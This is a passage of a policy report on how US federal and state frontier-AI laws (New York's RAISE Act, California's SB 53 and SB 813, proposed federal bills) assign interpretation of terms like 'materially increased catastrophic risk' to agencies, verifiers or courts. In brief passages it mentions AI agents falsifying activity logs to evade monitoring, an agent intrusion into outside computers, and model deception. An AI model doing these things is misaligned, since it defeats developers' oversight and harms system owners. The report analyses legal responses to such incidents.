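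Three bills in Congress would go further and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None has passed, and none would override stronger state laws, so a federal reading of a term would not automatically replace New York's. Federal and state laws may well use the same words, since the July version of one bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office), defined "foundation model" and "frontier AI framework" almost exactly as SB 53 does.

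The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Private verification organizations would assess developers. Presumably they would also do much of the everyday interpretation, and the government would decide a term's meaning mainly when it considered blocking a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but it requires developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Because the regulator would have to approve or refuse each release, it could not wait for a lawsuit before interpreting a difficult term.

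The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would give government the most control. Evaluators inside the companies would test models before even internal use, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". SB 53 also uses "meaningful human oversight", but leaves a developer or a judge to decide how much oversight is meaningful. Under the draft, an agency could specify that in advance. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

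Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would leave the decision to judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of death, injury or damage on the scale that SB 53 specifies. "Imminent" is a stricter test than SB 53's "material". If a model could help someone build a biological weapon over six months, the danger might be very large on the day of release, but a judge could reasonably doubt that it was imminent.

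Under the draft bill described in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. This may matter less than he suggests, because a court could not find an imminent risk on that scale without considering that harm. The more serious weakness is that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Each case would start from the statute's words,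 which only Congress could change.

A court could review an agency's decision for honesty and good reasons without deciding every technical question afresh. A judge's protection is useful because an agency that can define "safe" can also use the definition to punish a company that the president dislikes. This risk is a real argument for Anthropic's approach, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects the company's own experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch".

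The bills also differ in how they treat inconclusive evidence about a model. The MONITOR Act would probably keep the model off the market until the regulator was satisfied, while Anthropic's draft would let the developer release it. Evidence about a new kind of risk is usually inconclusive, so this difference may matter more than the wording of any definition.

| Proposal | What government could do | Who would decide a disputed case first |
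|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block a dangerous model | Private verifiers, then the federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval for release | The federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set binding standards, limit growth in capabilities, block release | The federal regulator |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a court to block a model | A federal court |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | Limit computing power; ask a court to halt dangerous activity | DIGIT on computing; a court on the rest |
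| Becker–Bonta bill (California) | Adjust caps on computing power | Office of Emergency Services |

The last bill in the table, from December 2026 and sponsored by California legislators Josh Becker and Mia Bonta, would have the Office of Emergency Services adjust computing caps every quarter. That is far more technical discretion than SB 53 gives any state body. California's ordinary procedure requires at least 45 days of public comment, followed by a legal review that can last 30 working days. Together these can take about 87 days of a roughly 91-day quarter, which would leave the office about four days to write each rule and answer the comments unless the legislature gave it a faster procedure. A cap is easy to apply once somebody has chosen the number, but it would not help a developer judge whether a deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

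### Capture, early mistakes and a growing remit

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem that political scientists call capture. DIGIT looks vulnerable to it because a few developers will pay its costs, supply most of its information and employ many of the people it might want to hire. Its confidential files will also make favouritism hard to spot. The fees are less worrying than they look because they are compulsory, so a company cannot withhold them after an unwelcome decision. DIGIT would also have to publish its draft rules and take comments on them. In California, developers make the first interpretation themselves, so a captured DIGIT would leave New York in roughly the same position. New York could be worse off in one respect, because an official rule written to suit the industry would give a developer a much better defence in court than its own opinion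 would.

An agency can also lock an early mistake into a binding rule. If DIGIT tied "materially increased" risk to a score on one hacking test, the rule would stop working once every new model got full marks. DIGIT would do better to specify the kind of evidence that counts, or to give each threshold an expiry date. The RAISE Act calls for DIGIT to recommend changes to the statute every year but sets no timetable for it to review its own rules.

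New York's first law has not yet taken effect, but legislators are already considering a wider role for the office. At the end of October, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop reports that the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. It would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have not released a product, and require quarterly reports on how much of their AI research is automated.

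Elected legislators would be making this change openly, so the usual complaint about officials quietly enlarging their own powers would not apply. But the change would raise the stakes of how terms are defined. A broad reading of "catastrophic risk" means more paperwork for a developer under the present act, and could justify cutting its computing power under the new bill. DIGIT might then read the term more narrowly to avoid lawsuits, and receive less information as a result. The legislature could prevent this by using a separate, stricter term for the power to restrict.

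### Whether DIGIT is an expert agency

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on September 21, almost six months after she signed the amended act. Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. That background is good preparation for drafting rules and running a register, but it would not obviously help him judge whether an agent falsified its logs to deceive its developer or to get a better score on a test.

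The parent department has some useful experience. According to a law firm's commentary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. It may also be able to share safety reports with other states. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. That would help California and Illinois, whose officials otherwise depend on what developers send them directly.

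New York also plans to build technical expertise outside the department. In November Hochul announced a $55 million research center at the state university in Binghamton. Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) reports that the center will conduct "independent" tests of frontier systems and train safety experts. Its researchers will examine, among other things, whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). If they advised DIGIT, it would have much of the expertise it now seems to lack. But the RAISE Act gives the center no role in interpreting the law, and DIGIT must restrict reports on internal use to people authorized to see them, so the two would need a formal arrangement.

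Access may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. A bank examiner can usually ask to see a bank's records, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no right to enter a lab, question its engineers or run its models. Under the current act, the office sees the company's own summary of each internal risk assessment. Even excellent engineers could not tell from a summary whether a test was too easy. DIGIT could use its power over reporting to ask for the underlying results, which would probably be a better subject for its first rule than the meaning of "material".

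## The case for private verifiers and tighter statutes

New York's office will depend on summaries that developers write, and California has no comparable office. Some reformers would rely on private experts to assess models. Others would write statutes that need less interpretation, either by specifying more of their content in numbers or by making developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they were careful.

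### What SB 813 creates

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The act creates the official status of "independent verification organization" for AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the metrics for doing so. The state's Government Operations Agency grants the status and can suspend or end it, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria, so the law may be in force for a year before any verifier qualifies.

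An applicant must show that it has competent staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency therefore judges the verifier's competence but lets the verifier decide what to measure. The act does not require the agency to define an acceptable level of risk.

An earlier version of the bill would have had a seven-member state commission publish two sets of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). One of them, a "minimum compliance standard", would have given criteria for deciding whether an AI system met the safety requirements of state law, which is close to the job of an expert interpreter. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that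 uses AI, and that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the usual rulemaking procedure. The final act includes neither the commission nor the standards. This was the third time in three years that California's legislature had considered giving a public body power to keep AI terms current and then dropped the idea.

A verifier's finding has very little legal effect. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A judge might well have admitted that evidence without this provision. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarizes an early version of the bill in which certification would have created a legal presumption that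 might have protected developers in civil suits.

Even this modest clause will need interpreting. It refers to the performance of an audit but not its result, so a developer that did badly could still try to cite it. It is also unclear which standards count. The agency must identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for verifiers, and working groups will advise on them, but the act does not direct the agency to adopt a standard for models.

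In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a verifier with access to the model could have tested it for long-range autonomy and published an opinion. That would have helped with the factual part of the dispute. But the dispute was also about wording, specifically whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" autonomy. Expertise in evaluating models doesn't help much with that question, and a verifier's answer to it wouldn't be binding.

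### The arguments of Fathom and Hadfield

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants experts to say what reasonable care requires before an accident and to keep updating the answer. Fathom argues in its newsletter, fathomai, that companies should have clear and cost-effective ways to meet the standard in advance. The prospect of a lawsuit would still give them a reason to seek verification. But the final act dropped the presumption, so companies now gain much less from verification than Fathom's argument requires. A developer might pay for an audit to impress customers or insurers, but the audit would give it little certainty about what a jury will decide.

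In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or better ways of reaching the required outcome, and they could pay engineers more than a government could. The government would handle the political part of interpretation, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable, and leave the technical part to the private regulators.

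That division of labour suits a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk", since engineers can estimate an increase in risk but have no special authority to decide how much is too much. But SB 813 lacks both features that make the proposal work. It does not require developers to buy verification, and the state does not set an outcome for verifiers to measure against. The House draft of June 2026 comes closer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the draft would require large developers to retain a licensed verifier twice a year and would let CAISI refer problems to the federal attorney general.

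*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a state law, signed on September 10, that requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. A company that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers must therefore pay for an outside audit, while the developer of the most capable model in the state may decline one.

### Who pays the verifier and who checks it

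SB 813 allows a verifier to take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable finding, but the verifier still has a reason to keep its client happy. If a verifier has five clients that pay equal fees and a harsh report drives one away, it loses a fifth of its income. Most verifiers specializing in frontier developers would be in this position because there are so few of those developers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities also chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

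Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the committee's analysis quotes, suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that they do not depend on any single developer. Insurers could also pay. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer has reason to want a strict inspection because it pays if the inspector misses something. But Trout and colleagues expect that the largest AI risks, including loss of control, will need special institutions and perhaps government backing, so ordinary insurers would have less money at stake in the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are about.

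The Government Operations Agency is supposed to check the verifiers, and its procedures must address risks that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports. But each verifier's yearly report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, and need not include its findings about any developer. The act does not provide for the agency to repeat a verifier's tests, and the bill came with no appropriation. An agency without AI engineers would find it hard to tell a lenient assessment from a sound one, so the shortage of public expertise would also weaken oversight of the verifiers.

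In response to the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses a similar body for AI. It also recommends protecting auditors who behave responsibly from lawsuits and from having their access to a model cut off. SB 813 provides neither protection and gives auditors no right to see a developer's records, but Illinois auditors will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work.

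The Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and no framework for disciplining auditors. This is a fair argument for building standards before requiring audits, but it would justify waiting indefinitely if nobody paid for the first audits. TechNet, one of those groups, also warned that states were developing different verification schemes and that their "best practices" might conflict.

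### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

A legislature can give private standards more weight than SB 813 does without creating a regulator, as Ohio did for data security in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business can defeat any tort claim in Ohio alleging that its failure to use reasonable security controls caused a data breach. To qualify for this defence, the business must have had a written security program, complied with it, and modelled it on a framework named in the statute. The named frameworks include several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the ISO 27000 family of international standards.

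The law replaces the question of whether a company's security was reasonable with whether it followed one of these documents, which is a narrower question that the company can prepare for. However, the program only has to "reasonably conform" to the framework, so the test still depends on the word the legislature was trying to make precise. The program must also suit the company's size, its resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, all of which a court would have to judge. *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) notes that the company has the burden of proof, and an article for the Ohio State Bar Association criticizes the act for not explaining how to establish conformity.

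It is unclear whether any court has applied the defence. Neither Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) nor Crowell's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), two law firms' surveys of such laws, cites a decision applying it. When the law was new, one of its backers told The Akron Legal News that later legislation could address weaknesses that came up in court. More than seven years later, Ohio is better evidence that legislatures like the idea than that it clarifies the law. Utah and Iowa have adopted comparable defences, and Connecticut has adopted a weaker version that blocks only punitive damages. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

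Crowell adds that these laws do not stop people from suing, and that they leave companies exposed to regulators and breach-of-contract claims. An Ohio-style defence for frontier AI would not have prevented Bonta's case against OpenAI, since he is a public enforcer and did not sue for negligence.

Copying Ohio would also be difficult because its legislature could name frameworks that security professionals had used for years, while no framework for catastrophic AI risk has a comparable record. Ohio also gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer could still have its defence at the end of the year while following a framework written for agents that could complete tasks only an eighth as long.

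### Bright lines

Lawyers call a rule with a sharp boundary a bright line. Examples include thresholds of more than 10^26 operations or more than $500 million in revenue. A clerk can apply such rules, which reduces the need for an expert interpreter. They also make disagreement between states less likely, because the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois would have much less room to disagree about the meaning of $500 million than about the meaning of "material".

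A numerical threshold is only as certain as the rule for what counts towards it. Suppose an AI model helps with twelve separate attacks in a year, each of which kills nine people. No attack comes near the threshold in SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in July 2026 has a higher threshold of 100 deaths, but it counts deaths over twelve months together, so the total of 108 would meet it.

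Numerical thresholds also become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a computing threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Inflation makes a damage threshold cover smaller disasters than the law's drafters intended. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money. A statute could index the damage threshold to inflation, but there is no official index of training efficiency. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, argued that technical requirements in a statute risk "becoming obsolete before implementation".

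Iowa's cybersecurity law shows that a clear numerical threshold can also measure the wrong thing. As Quinn Emanuel explain, a company qualifies for the defence only if its security program costs at least as much as its maximum probable loss from a breach. A company that expects to lose up to $5 million must spend at least $5 million to qualify, even if a $500,000 program would remove nearly all the risk. This test is easier to apply than a "reasonable" standard, but it would make little sense for a frontier developer whose worst-case loss is tens of billions of dollars.

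Bright-line rules probably work best for events. California could replace the deception test in SB 53 with a duty to report whenever a model gains access to a computer outside the developer's control without the owner's permission. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and the three cases Anthropic found. Like the amendment OpenAI requested, it would avoid the question of deception. But it would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent that opens a folder somebody forgot to lock. A court might still have to decide what counts as permission, for instance when a website is open to the public but its terms forbid automated visitors.

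### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a template for state legislatures, would remove more judgement about a developer's conduct than any threshold does. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. Courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. A judge normally decides whether an activity belongs in that group, but the bill would instead declare the development, training and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous".

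The main practical argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the summary published with the bill, is that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are "locked inside" a few labs. A second argument is that a jury in a negligence case may have to choose between experts who disagree about how much a precaution would have reduced the risk, whereas under strict liability the developer pays for the harm whichever expert is right. The developer can then decide what to spend on precautions using its own estimate of the risk, which no outsider has to check. This works only up to the value of the developer's assets and insurance, a limit that matters a great deal for catastrophes.

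The bill has four triggers: 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, and "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". The last has no numerical threshold, so a court would have to decide how long a power cut must last, or how many hospitals must close, for a disruption to be significant.

The main dispute would be over causation. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital network and 100 patients die. If the developer can show that one of them would have died anyway, the count falls to 99, and the other 99 families lose their claim under this threshold. They would have to prove significant disruption instead or sue for negligence. A medical dispute about one patient could therefore decide the legal basis of every case. Causation raises a different problem when a person uses an AI model to make a weapon. SB 53 excludes information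 that is already public in much the same form. The model bill has no such exclusion, so a judge or jury would have to decide whether the AI model "caused" deaths when a determined attacker might have found the same help in a library.

The bill's scope is also less clear than its summary suggests. The summary describes the covered models as trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in the bill that figure is part of the definition of a developer. A company that had once done a training run of that size might therefore be strictly liable for a much smaller model, if the model was general enough and capable of catastrophic harm. The exemptions for businesses that use or resell AI refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. For developers that release a model's weights, liability extends for five years to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm, which reintroduces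 foreseeability, a central question in negligence law.

Strict liability would not have helped with the disputes of 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and fell far below the property damage threshold, and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint alleged no harm. Strict liability determines who pays after a disaster, so a state would still need another way to decide which warning signs a developer must report.

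| Approach | What it would settle | Words still open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 verifier | Nothing conclusively, though its tests could be evidence of risk or care | "reasonable care", "in conjunction with", "standard identified under this chapter" |
| Ohio-style defence | Which documents a careful company may follow | "reasonably conforms", "comply" |
| Bright line for intrusions | Whether deception or increased risk is necessary | "permission", "control" |
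| Strict liability | Whether the developer's care matters | "caused", "significant disruption", "reasonably foreseeable", "proximate cause" |

These proposals support parts of the case for courts and parts of the case for agencies. A state can obtain technical expertise without building a regulator, which weakens one of the main arguments for an agency. But SB 813 has no procedure for resolving disagreements between verifiers. If one verifier found that a model has long-range autonomy and another, hired by the developer a month later, found that it does not, the developer would presumably publish the second report. If the attorney general sued, a judge would have to decide which report to believe. fathomai accepts that courts must keep the power to redefine the standard of care, and the Future of Life Institute's proposal leaves existing claims and the powers of state agencies intact.

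## When courts must follow an agency's reading

Suppose DIGIT, the New York office with rulemaking power, issues a rule explaining when a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer asks a court to strike down the rule. The judge finds the office's reading sensible but would have chosen a different one. Supporters of a specialist regulator would generally want her to uphold the rule, because the office should know more about AI than she does. Supporters of courts would want her to consider the office's reading and then decide for herself. Lawyers use "deference" to mean the weight a court gives an agency's reading in place of its own, and federal judges have changed their approach to it more than once since the 1940s.

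### Four federal cases

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The official in charge of federal wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that his views did not bind judges but could guide them. Their weight depended on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave them "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

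*Chevron* (1984) gave agencies much more deference. The Clean Air Act required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then avoid needing a permit for a dirtier boiler by cutting emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this using a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on it, she had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if she would have read the statute differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) identifies the assumptions behind this test: an ambiguity is an implied grant of power to the agency, agencies have more expertise than courts in the statutes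 they administer, and agencies are politically accountable.

Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, represent the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgement, so a position invented for a lawsuit doesn't qualify. This kind of deference applies only after an agency has made a rule. If a DIGIT rule required reports of "serious evidence of evasion", for example, the office might later have to explain what "serious" meant.

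In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for observers they had to carry on some voyages. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law" for themselves. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, and no other reading is permissible. *Skidmore* survives, so courts still consider a federal agency's reading. How much weight that reading carries is unsettled, and Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that appeals courts have started to diverge.

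### Roberts and Kagan on technical questions

The government had defended *Chevron* partly on the ground that agencies understand their subjects. Roberts replied that *Chevron* required judges to defer even on ambiguities that had little to do with an agency's technical knowledge. He added that Congress does not necessarily take the power to interpret a term away from the courts when the term is technical, and that courts had interpreted such terms before 1984. Judges can also draw on the briefs of the parties and outside groups, who are "steeped in the subject matter". He wrote that an agency's reading may be "especially informative" when it rests on facts within its expertise, but that agencies, unlike courts, "have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities".

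Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that ordinary legal methods cannot settle the meaning of some statutory terms. One statute covers any "protein", so somebody has to decide whether a particular chain of amino acids qualifies. Another protects "distinct" populations of a species, and officials had to decide whether Washington State's western gray squirrels were distinct when their genes did not differ markedly from those of other squirrels. A third called for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. In her view, the judgement that remains in such cases requires scientific knowledge, long experience of a regulatory scheme, or a choice of policy, for which officials, unlike judges, answer to an elected president. Near the end of her dissent she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

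She had already raised AI at the oral argument. Before the ruling, Bullock (2024) agreed in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that AI might suffer more than other fields. Agencies would often have to apply old statutes to a technology nobody had foreseen, and AI systems are unusually prone to behave unexpectedly.

Kagan's canyon example fits the state AI laws well, because dictionary definitions cannot settle how much is "substantial" or "material". But expertise in measuring noise cannot determine how much quiet visitors should have, so Kagan has to rely on political accountability for that part of the question. Roberts's claim that the parties will inform the judge is weaker for frontier models than for fisheries, because one party, the developer, usually holds most of the evidence. DIGIT, which depends largely on developers' own summaries, would have much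 the same problem.

Roberts also complained that *Chevron* let agencies change their readings freely, disrupting people who had relied on the old ones, but the evidence for this is poor. In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) examined two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies rarely reversed their readings.

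### What federal agencies kept

Congress can still let an agency make the final decision, within limits, by delegating power to it. The Supreme Court has recognized that a statute can do this by expressly letting an agency define a term, letting it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or telling it to regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides where the agency's power ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, not whether she would have made the same choice.

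One of the court's examples of express delegation is a federal nuclear law that requires companies to notify the regulator of a defect that could create "a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Like the AI laws in California and New York, it imposes a duty to report a danger without specifying how serious the danger must be, but it also names the body that decides, which the AI laws do not.

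The words "reasonable" and "material" in a statute do not by themselves delegate power to an agency. The flexible words the court had in mind describe what an agency may do. In SB 53, "materially" describes which events a company must report, so its flexibility gives no official extra power. New York's section 1429, which authorizes rules "as needed" to implement the act, comes much closer to the court's examples. Sohoni (2025), in *Chevron's Legacy*, points out that none of the statutes the court cited uses "magic words", so a general grant may be enough. How broadly judges will read such grants is still uncertain.

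Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and predictions. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after writing a long report on its environmental effects. An appeals court faulted the board for not studying enough of the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It said that judges decide independently what a statute means but should give substantial deference to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much depth. By that reasoning, an expert agency's finding that an incident had raised the yearly chance of a major cyberattack tenfold would be hard to overturn, but a judge would have more freedom to decide whether the rise was "material".

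This kind of deference would have little effect under the current AI laws because there may be no official finding to defer to. Neither California's emergency office nor DIGIT holds hearings to decide whether a company should have reported an incident. If the attorney general sues, the trial court finds the facts itself.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued over unwanted faxes. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court considered itself bound by that ruling. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that, unless Congress has provided otherwise, a trial court in an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself, with appropriate respect for the agency's view, even if nobody challenged the agency's ruling when it came out.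 A company can therefore lose the benefit of a reading it relied on. The case binds only federal courts applying federal law, but developers should consider this risk before treating an official's lenient reading as permission.

### State laws and state doctrines

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act are state laws, so these federal cases don't determine how much deference a state office gets. In *Loper Bright*, the court interpreted a federal statute about federal agencies. As Sohoni notes, it did not rest its holding on the Constitution; doing so might have put more pressure on the states to follow.

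*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) reviewed the 28 state decisions that cited *Loper Bright* in its first six months and found that the ruling was generally not relevant to state administrative law. Hawaii's Supreme Court condemned it, while courts in states that had already abandoned deference, or never had it, tended to approve. If a developer cites *Loper Bright* against a DIGIT rule, New York judges may adopt its reasoning but are not required to.

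California's leading case is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had given away musical instruments as promotional gifts, and the state tax board claimed tax on them. The board relied on a short published summary of its own lawyers' opinion, which an appeal court treated as binding. California's Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. It distinguished an agency's interpretation of a statute from a rule the agency makes under power delegated by the legislature. Such a rule has much the same force as a statute, and a court asks only whether it is within the delegated power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose.

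If an agency only states its view of what a statute means, a court decides the question itself and gives that view whatever weight the circumstances justify. The view gets more weight if the agency has a "comparative interpretive advantage", for instance because the text is technical or closely tied to facts and policy. It also gets more weight if it is "probably correct" because senior officials considered it carefully, kept to it over time or invited public comment on it. This approach is close to *Skidmore*. The court still enforces the distinction. In 2025 it sent back a dispute over payments for rooftop solar power because the lower court had deferred too much to the state's utilities commission.

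In New York, whether courts must follow an agency's reading depends on the kind of knowledge the question requires. *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980) was about lost earnings after a car accident. The statute set a limit of $1,000 a month and a deduction of 20%. The state's insurance superintendent took the deduction from the limit, so no victim could receive more than $800 a month. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, took it from the victim's earnings instead. Someone who had earned $1,500 a month therefore had $1,200 left after the deduction and could collect the full $1,000.

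The court explained that judges defer to an agency's rational reading when the question requires knowledge of how an industry operates or an evaluation of factual data. When the question is purely one of reading the statute, judges give the agency's expertise little weight, and they give no weight to a regulation that contradicts the statute's clear wording. The insurance department that lost the case later became part of the Department of Financial Services, which now includes DIGIT. In 2022 the same court upheld the new department's rule that sellers of life insurance must act in the customer's "best interest", and rejected the argument that the rule was too vague.

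Illinois courts also decide legal questions for themselves, but they give substantial weight to a reasonable reading by the agency that administers an ambiguous statute. They defer more when an agency has applied a legal term to the facts of a case before it, reversing only if the agency was clearly wrong. The Illinois AI act does not set up agency hearings on incidents. It is also unclear who would count as administering the act's definitions, because both the attorney general and the emergency agency receive incident reports.

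### One phrase, three readers

Suppose three officials agree that a model demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" if it falsifies its own activity logs to avoid monitoring, even if no damage follows. The first, who works for California's Office of Emergency Services, gives this view at a legislative hearing. The second, an attorney general, puts it in a complaint against a developer. The third, the head of DIGIT, adopts it as a rule under section 1429 after public comment.

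| Reader | Legal category | Likely weight in court |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-services official at a hearing | Informal interpretation | Almost none |
| Attorney general in a complaint | Argument by a party | Only as much as its reasoning deserves |
| DIGIT in a rule | Rule under delegated power | Binding if rational and consistent with the statute |

Under *Yamaha*, a court would have little reason to give weight to the official's answer. His office is acquiring some expertise, so it might one day have an interpretive advantage over the courts. But an answer to a legislator's question is not a considered position published with reasons, and SB 53 gives the office no power to define the phrase. Even *Chevron* would not have helped, because it applied mainly to rules made after public comment and to formal decisions. The same is true of the office's actual statement in August 2026 that OpenAI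 "did not meet the threshold", which supported the opposite reading.

The office could not solve this by writing its view into an internal manual and applying it to every developer. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), California's Supreme Court gave no deference to a labor agency's enforcement policy because the agency should have adopted it as a regulation. The court then interpreted the law independently and reached the same result as the agency, so an agency's reading can be correct even when the policy containing it is invalid.

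The attorney general's complaint gets no deference, since it is one side's argument in a dispute. It could still influence the judge if it explained well how falsified logs weaken a developer's control over its models. A formal opinion from the same office would carry more weight, because it is not written to win a case.

DIGIT's rule would be by far the strongest, but a New York court would probably not treat every part of the phrase alike. Whether falsified logs are evidence of greater risk depends on how monitoring works and how models behave, and courts tend to defer to the agency on such questions under *Kurcsics*. The choice of a baseline for measuring the increase is also partly technical. It is less clear that a court would defer on the meaning of "materially". If the rule counted every increase, a court could strike it down for reading the word out of the statute. If it required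 a tenfold increase, a developer could argue that the office had made a policy choice that belongs to the legislature. New York's courts have struck down some rules on that ground, including a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987).

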